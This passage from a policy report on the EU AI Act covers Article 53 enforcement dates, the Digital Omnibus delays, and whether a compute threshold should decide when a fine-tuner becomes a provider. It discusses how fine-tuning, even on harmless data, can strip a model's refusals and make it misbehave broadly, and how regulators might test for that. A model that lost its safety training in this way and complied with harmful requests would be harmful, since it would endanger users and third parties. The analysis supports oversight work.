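The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025, which include Llama-3, Mistral-7B and many of the other models in the experiments above.

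The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel where companies that build on other developers' models can report inadequate documentation. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Those questions concerned the companies' own models and safety practices, not customers' fine-tuning.

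The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has changed other parts of the Act, but the Commission's online version, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Article 53 as of July 27, 2026. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The personnel department in Hacker and Holweg's example therefore has until December 2027 to comply with them.

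### Whether compute is the right measure

The main argument for a high threshold is that most modifications are small, and many of those who make them are individuals or small companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a way to support innovation by sparing most modifiers a provider's duties. A compute figure is also fairly easy to check. Hacker and Holweg favor a different test but agree that this one makes compliance more predictable. They also accept that testing every fine-tuned model for new risks would considerably burden companies that lack the necessary skills.

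The high threshold may also reduce safety less than it appears to. Below the systemic-risk level, a modifier that became a provider would mainly have to produce documents. Article 53 does not expressly require it to test whether the model's refusals survived the modification, or to restore them. Lowering the threshold would therefore create more paperwork for people who fine-tune small models, without necessarily making those models safer.

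Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, stresses that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects depending on whether it is used to add or remove them. Hacker and Holweg note that even small training runs can make a model misbehave broadly.

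Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring changes in behavior directly. Their preferred measure scores the original and modified models on several broad abilities and adds up the absolute differences. It would miss a loss of safety training, since a model that stopped refusing harmful requests but kept its abilities would score close to zero. They recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and leave a measure of tendencies for future work. Their alternative measure compares the two models' answers question by question. A regulator could use it with harmful requests, although it works best with multiple-choice questions.

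Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks. They worry that, without such a rule, a company could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

Their proposal handles deliberate or obvious dangers better than the accidental loss of refusals. They regard fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data as generally unproblematic, but ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals in many of the experiments above, so reviewing the training file alone would not reveal the problem. They also recommend that the developer test the original model and the modifier test the new one. These tests could reveal the loss if both parties used the same harmful and harmless requests.

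Regulators could instead put more duties on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, which would be practical for hosted services but not for published weights. Regulators could also require developers to specify when a modification is likely to exceed any safety "buffers". That would tell whoever updates a model how much fine-tuning its safety training can withstand, but developers may be unable to predict this reliably. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, and they doubt one will emerge soon.
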